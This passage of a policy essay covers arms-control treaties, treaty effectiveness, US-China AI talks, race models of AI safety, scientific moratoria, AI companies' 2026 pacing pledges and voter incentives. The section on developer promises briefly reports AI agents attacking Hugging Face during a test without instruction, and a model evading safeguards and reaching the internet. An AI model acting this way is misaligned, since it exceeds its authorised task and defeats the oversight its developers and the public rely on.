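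The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. Within about two years of its signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that used civilian drug and vaccine research as cover for weapons work. Belfield describes the Soviet programme as the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

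Sears's theory is about whether great powers agree to act, as they did in 1972. It is less useful for explaining whether they will comply. Self-interest is also a simpler explanation for Nixon's decision than concern for humanity. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could become a cheap means of mass killing for poorer states. The Soviet government evidently valued the weapons more. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had thought the American renunciation was a trick. A state can break an agreement partly because it assumes that the other side is already breaking it, and without inspections nobody could correct that assumption.

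Belfield's other example is an unusually close comparison because it involved the same two rivals, with the same leaders and the same distrust. In May 1972, only weeks after the convention opened for signature, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. But missile defences of that period needed enormous radars, which satellites could photograph. In 1983 the Americans spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. After years of denial, the Soviet Union conceded the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

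The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It may have held better than the Biological Weapons Convention only partly because violations were easier to see. Cheating on missile defence would also have gained less, since neither side was sure that the defences would work. Still, the two treaties are evidence against any theory that looks only at how leaders describe a threat. Appeals to all humanity were much more prominent in the biological negotiations, yet the agreement that held was a technical bargain about radars and interceptors.

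### Where rivals have accepted limits

After the superpowers failed to control their own nuclear weapons, they cooperated to keep them from other states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason, though alliances, cost and threats also held states back. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread. The treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to give up anything immediately, only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

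The case of Iran shows how much enforcement depends on the great powers, even when verification works. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security arrangements. It recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002, international inspectors confirmed the breach of the treaty, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The inspectors found it in compliance, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then gradually abandoned its commitments. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

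The Chemical Weapons Convention provides stronger evidence that great powers will accept limits on themselves. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stockpiles, admitted foreign inspectors and destroyed their declared weapons. Russia finished by 2017 and the United States by 2023, both years later than the convention allowed. Any member may also request a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, but by 2024 none had. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons and, as Wasil and colleagues note, lost some of its rights as a member.

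The Montreal Protocol is a relevant precedent because the dangerous products it controls were valuable and every major economy made them. It also provides a test of a great power's compliance. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply within about a year. Scientists could detect these changes without entering Chinese factories because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

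The strategic arms reduction treaties went furthest in opening one great power's weapons to another. Under the first, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors stayed permanently outside certain missile plants in each other's country and could check any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The treaty created no authority above the two states. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus, and either state could withdraw. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, partly through these treaties and partly because both governments decided on their own that they had too many.

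| Arrangement | What the great powers had to give up | How rivals could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The most powerful weapon in existence, or the chance to build it | A new authority with its own plants and inspectors | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nothing at once | Inspectors, mainly in other states | Slower spread |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weapons that the United States valued little | No inspections | A vast secret Soviet programme |
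| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences that might not have worked | Satellites | Thirty years of limits |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | Trade records and air samples | Near-elimination |
| Strategic arms treaties, 1991–2026 | Weapons beyond what deterrence required | Satellites and inspectors | Deep cuts, then expiry |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Weapons of limited use against prepared armies | Inspectors | Destruction of declared stockpiles |

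Great powers have kept to limits on themselves when rivals could check compliance and the sacrifice was bearable. The table contains no example of a great power giving up a technology that it expected to be decisive. This is a serious problem for proposals for common control of advanced AI, because many officials in Washington and Beijing expect AI to be decisive. The record would be more encouraging if these officials came to believe that a lone lead would endanger the leader too, for instance because the leader might lose control of its own system. In the two-state game, that belief would lower the value of racing alone, even without sanctions.

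### What a large study of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is valuable because it attempts to count the evidence, whereas selected cases can support almost any view of treaties. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, told Democracy Without Borders that his team searched eleven databases over ten years and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of the effects of treaties and statistically pooled the results of the 82 that were good enough for a meta-analysis.

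Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at design features that negotiators could change. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties for violations, showed the potential to make the unsuccessful kinds of treaty work better. Where treaties had effects, they seemed to work through social pressure and changing norms rather than through slower legal processes.

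The finding on enforcement agrees with the two-state game, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because trade treaties differ from the others in more than their penalties. If one country raises a tariff illegally, the injured country can raise its own, and exporters in both have a reason to demand a settlement. A government that finds a secret virus laboratory abroad would be unlikely to respond by opening one itself. Copying a trade agreement's dispute panels into a weapons treaty would therefore not reproduce the conditions that make those panels effective.

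Conclusions about security treaties need caution for other reasons too. Studies of this kind usually compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. That is possible for a human rights treaty with a hundred members, but an arms agreement between two superpowers has no comparison group, and nobody can observe how many nuclear wars would have happened without it. States also tend to join treaties they already intend to obey, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Averages can hide large differences between treaties, such as the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Penalties that work on a small member may be useless against a state with a veto and a nuclear arsenal.

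Even so, the study means that anyone proposing a new treaty on dangerous technology can't assume signatures will change behaviour, and needs to explain why this treaty would be an exception. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that negotiators should include enforcement. But it is hard to find anyone able to enforce a treaty against great powers.

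### Nuclear and biological limits in late 2026

New START, the last arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers, expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped American inspections in August 2022. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance the following January, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other as before.

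On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first joint summit of the leaders of Sears's three great powers. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised dialogue on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limit on any weapon. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, said in the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

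Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it insists that they make substantial cuts first. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would make the gap permanent, much as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would preserve the American lead. Equal percentage cuts would shrink the gap in numbers but leave China just as far behind in proportion. A common ceiling would look fairer to China, but if it were set at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal and still comply, so American leaders might reasonably question what they had gained.

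Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. It would require much less of them than disarmament and could still help, because a leader who can reach a rival quickly has at least a chance of correcting a mistake before it leads to an attack. Lewis-Jones cites a war game in which American researchers played out a conflict over Taiwan fifteen times, and three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. That 20% rate is not an estimate of how often a real war would escalate, because the players and rules were artificial.

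Efforts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention have lasted for more than three decades. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol with declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspectors could miss a secret programme yet expose the commercial secrets of honest companies. A working group that members set up in 2022 has returned to the subject, but it decides by consensus and failed to agree on a package of measures in December 2024. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The next review conference is due by 2027.

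Software might help find suspicious patterns in trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, but it would not solve the older problem that a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. States would also have to trust the people who built the software and chose its data, so independent experts would probably need to test any system made by one great power.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

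AI is the only one of Sears's three cases whose outcome is still open. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on the benefits and risks of advanced AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. They did not agree on a name for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American term, while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts are otherwise nearly identical, and both provide for another exchange in or by November.

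On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said their dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two countries would go on competing and their interests would not always coincide.

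After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China understands the agreement the same way, it goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

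A promise of this kind is very hard to verify. An officer who approves each target after an hour's thought and one who presses a button every three seconds are both "involved", and a foreign government can't tell them apart by satellite. The promise also doesn't restrict the development of more capable systems.

The leaders are far apart on that subject. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump said in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit on the same day, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation." Xi has called for international cooperation on AI and offered help to developing countries, which would also increase Chinese influence. The United States continues to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions may slow China, but they also give Beijing a reason to see American talk of shared risk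 as a way to protect an American lead.

Sears would probably have seen both of his competing descriptions here. The dialogue reflects the view that AI is a danger to both countries, while the speeches and the chip restrictions reflect the view that it is a contest between them. The second view has so far influenced both governments' actions much more.

In the two-state game, talks and an incident channel can raise each side's confidence in the other, but they cannot reduce the payoff from racing alone. Sanctions could, but either country could veto sanctions against itself in the Security Council. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal that would not need a council, in which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that each power might deter the other from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold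 War's mutual assured destruction. The threat would reduce the payoff from racing alone, as sanctions would, but each side would have to know when the other was close to success, and a mistaken act of sabotage could start a war.

Rival powers may find it hard to share methods of testing AI. Hatz reports a historical study by Jeffrey Ding of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. Exchanging information about simpler technologies was fairly easy, but more complex ones required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Sharing tests of advanced AI models may require similar trust, since a detailed description of how a model fails can also reveal how it works. Another study in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, used a mathematical model of technology races and found that investment in safety can sometimes increase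 the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Shared tests would be most useful if both governments also agreed on what a developer must do after a model fails one.

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Nine years later, they signed their first treaties limiting long-range missiles and missile defences. By then, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The United States and China have no comparable way to see what AI systems a rival is training in its data centres, and neither has yet agreed to let the other inspect them.

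## Whether competing developers can hold back together

Most advanced AI systems belong to companies, which decide what to train long before governments can negotiate or legislate about it. Scientists have also sometimes had to decide what to do before governments could act. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to start an explosive chain reaction. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project.

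Developers usually learn of a new capability first, and they control the laboratory or computers it depends on, while legislators respond more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

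A law that covered only products on sale could also apply too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. At that stage, only the developer can hold back.

### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how rivalry affects such decisions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

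A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, because its own safety matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

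More teams make the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team bears the added risk half the time when it has one rival and only a fifth of the time when it has four.

The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

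| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever there is any risk to reduce. Extra teams nearly always increase it, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. When *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

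Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model can take more risks when they know how skilled they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge do neither. This does not necessarily count against inspection, which helps rival states trust each other, because the knowledge in the model is about skill and the teams have no way to make agreements. An inspector who confirmed that each company was taking the precautions it had promised, without revealing how far its research had got, might make an agreement possible without speeding up the race.

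The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that there is one finish line, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows development. AI companies release one system after another, so they have no single finish line, and a company that is behind can still do damage. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would help than for estimating the danger.

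One such change is in developers' beliefs. If every team thought a disaster would be ten times as bad as a rival's success, *e* would be 0.1. With five fully informed teams, the risk would then fall from 67% to about 12%.

### When one misjudgement is enough

Developers who feel no hostility toward each other can still cause a disaster through the unilateralist's curse, as in the earlier example of 300 well-meaning scientists who all know a dangerous result. Bostrom and colleagues show that far fewer actors are enough. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful act, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five actors and 88% with twenty.

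The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but only one landowner, Thomas Austin, needed to think a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War.

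Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": when any one of several people could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, enough that the group no longer acts too often. They can share their evidence and try to agree, or accept the group's decision even if it doesn't persuade them. They can also lower their own estimate of the benefit, on the assumption that everyone else who could act has decided not to. In one of the paper's examples, each of two actors should go ahead only if the benefit seems greater than 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates. With four actors, the benefit must seem greater than the typical error itself.

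*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, correctly stresses that among people who can act alone, the curse affects only those who ignore their own fallibility. Discounting has the advantage of requiring no communication, but each actor must guess how many others could do the same thing, and a laboratory working in secret may not know.

If five actors make independent errors and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful act, a majority vote would approve it less than 1% of the time. But if the act is beneficial and each actor has a 60% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, a majority vote would block it 68% of the time. If each could act alone, at least one would go ahead 92% of the time. A vote also gives little protection if all the actors make the same mistake, perhaps because they want to sell the same product.

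*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this weakness and quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. Reformers and inventors have often been right when most people around them were wrong. The case for conformity is therefore strongest where mistakes are irreversible. If a group wrongly blocks a useful experiment, someone can still run it the next year, but a virus that has spread around the world can't be recalled.

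The same calculation applies to a joint pause. If any one of five companies can end the pause by resuming work, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to, the pause has a 59% chance of holding.

### How biologists have held back

Biologists have tried collective restraint several times. By 1973 they had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts that Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues then asked scientists to defer some of these experiments until they could hold a conference. The experiments had not harmed anyone, and Berg acknowledged that waiting would delay or even end some worthwhile research. As far as anyone can tell, scientists complied.

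In 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Their recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation in the United States and elsewhere. But only one bioethicist took part, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram notes that this raises the question of whether the scientists were trying to prevent stricter rules from outside.

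In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers stopped experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Two laboratories had already achieved this in ferrets. The researchers planned to pause for 60 days but waited about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funding from a wider class of such experiments, and the researchers could not end this pause themselves.

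Restraint failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The organisers of an international summit had called such a step irresponsible in 2015. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a specific crime. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium on using gene editing to create children.

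The most recent case concerns mirror-image bacteria, which don't yet exist. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked colleagues not to build such bacteria and funders not to pay for the work. Some of the 38 had themselves been working towards mirror-image life.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Cost of waiting | Backing by law | Result |
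|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Months of delayed research | None at first; guidelines followed | Apparently full compliance |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012–13 | A few laboratories, mostly with public funding | About a year of delay | None at first; a US funding pause followed | The researchers kept the pause |
| Gene-edited babies, since 2015 | Any clinic with the right skills | Little for most; fame for whoever was first | Bans in many countries; weak penalties in China until later | One scientist went ahead |
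| Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024 | The few laboratories able to attempt it | Low, since success was probably a decade or more away | No specific ban when the scientists made their appeal | Too early to tell |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | A few American and Chinese companies | Revenue, and perhaps the lead | US state rules, but no law that imposes a pause | Partial and recent |

Restraint in biology worked best when there were few laboratories, they lost little by waiting, and public funders could reinforce the restraint. We can't tell from these cases which condition mattered most, because the conditions mostly occurred together. AI companies are also few, but they lose far more by waiting, and most of their money comes from customers and investors instead of public research agencies.

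### What AI developers promised in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were therefore not asking for an immediate pause. In the same month, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test without being told to.

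Siddiqui (2026) reported in early September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary joint pause with rival companies. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training could have freed some computing power, so caution may not have been the only motive.

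Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

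Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected downsides but thought pacing worthwhile. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also favoured independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, supported the idea too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

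At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They said that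 OpenAI's pause, which began in September after a model evaded safeguards and reached the internet, had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Pledges and verified conduct

The commitment to admit evaluators has produced the most results that outsiders can check. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

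Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

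OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The arrangement could satisfy the accord but not the pledge, since the accord seems to require less.

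*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. It also warns that a company could write risk reports that meet a legal requirement without revealing much. Evaluators could catch some of this, but only if they can see more than the company chooses to show them.

The training pauses are harder to verify, because the public evidence for them comes mainly from the companies. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also reports that smaller-scale research has continued, which will offset some of the delay. METR's researchers may be able to tell whether the main training run has started, but a competitor can't. That matters because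 Altman and Brockman complain that a cautious company doesn't know what standards its rivals apply.

It is also unclear how much the delay has cost Anthropic. The announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading, and the price rose 16% that day. But an analyst recommended the shares and a major index added the company on the same day, so the rise is poor evidence of how investors saw the delay.

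### Whether private restraint can replace public rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies can improve one another's behaviour through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. The effect may be real, but the evidence is his own account. He also admits that leading the field speeds up the race, though it gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals.

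According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants binding rules because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He proposes a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. The race model would lead us to expect this difference, since a team risks less by being cautious when its rivals must be equally cautious.

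Competition law is another reason companies can't agree to slow down without government involvement, because a joint decision by competitors to do so could count as an illegal cartel. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The Asilomar biologists didn't face this problem because they were deferring experiments, not withholding products from a market. AI companies would need a law or government permission even for a private agreement.

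Private restraint may still prepare the way for public rules. After Asilomar, regulators could start from containment levels that scientists already understood. Lawmakers could similarly require every leading AI company to accept the terms METR has at Anthropic, and by then they would know whether those terms had helped uncover anything useful. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking supervisors working inside large banks, although banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors.

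The companies would also influence the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. In October 2026, critics saw further evidence of this in a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is open and the public is wary. But the companies might gain from a slowdown even without capturing regulators, because each new generation of models costs much more to train than the last.

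OpenAI's proposed limit could leave much for the companies to decide. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models could pass each successive level of intelligence. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing. Engineers are well placed to judge whether a safeguard works, but deciding how much more intelligent than people a machine should be allowed to become is not an engineering question. Altman and Brockman don't explain who else would have a say in that decision, what role governments would have, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

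## What voters support and what they reward

Most voters have no direct say over a treaty or an AI model, but they elect the governments that could regulate companies and make agreements with rival states. A democratic leader has to find terms that both foreign governments and enough people at home will accept, and later governments have to keep to them.

### Agreements that have to win at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with one another at the first level, and each seeks ratification at home at the second, either in a formal vote or through the informal consent of parties, officials and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that could be ratified at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

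Suppose two countries are negotiating how many foreign inspections of laboratories to allow each year. A majority of country A's senate would accept up to 40, and country B's parliament insists on at least 30. If A needs only a simple majority, any number from 30 to 40 could pass in both countries. But if A's constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and the extra senators needed would accept no more than 25, no treaty could pass in both, even though a majority in each legislature would vote for the same one.

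Ratification also complicates the game between two rivals, in which each state was a single player. Putnam distinguished a government that deliberately breaks its word from one that cannot deliver what its leader promised. A rival therefore has to judge both whether the other state's leader is honest and how its legislature will vote.

One of Putnam's examples is the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate in 1919 and which created the League of Nations. Many Republican senators would accept the treaty only with reservations, chiefly one that left Congress to decide whether American forces would defend other members. Wilson urged Democrats to reject that version. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed. The United States never joined the League, although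 most senators had been willing to join in some form.

Leaders can sometimes enlarge their win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. *The Ratification Premium* points out that even democratic leaders can escape some constraints by making deals with other elites, and that dovish presidents can use such deals too. To help win Republican votes for New START, which limited deployed warheads, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the American nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

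After a country ratifies an agreement, its voters can still elect a government that leaves it. President Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO, President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump restarted it on his first day back in 2025. If each new government had a 10% chance of leaving an agreement, the chance that a country would still be a member after ten terms would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the agreement needed three such countries, the chance that all three would still be members would be about 4%. A treaty that has to last for generations therefore needs protection against ordinary changes of government, such as benefits that voters would notice losing.

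### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is invisible. Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied a milder version of this problem in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in almost every US county for the elections from 1988 to 2004. They then compared changes within each county, allowing for national swings.

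Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in a county by about 0.8 percentage points, and each additional vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

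Yet preparedness spending was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. They put the total at about $15 per dollar when they included later years, assuming a 4% interest rate and a 6% yearly loss of effectiveness. These figures are averages, so an extra dollar would have achieved less if officials had already chosen the most useful projects.

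Voters may care less about when a benefit arrives than about whether it comes to them personally, so the word "myopic" in the title may not be the best description of them. They did not reward preparedness projects more when the projects began and ended within one presidential term, and looking only at the year before an election gave similar results. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not shared relief such as clearing debris. This is hardly more encouraging for laboratory inspections or limits on AI, whose benefits do not come as payments to individuals.

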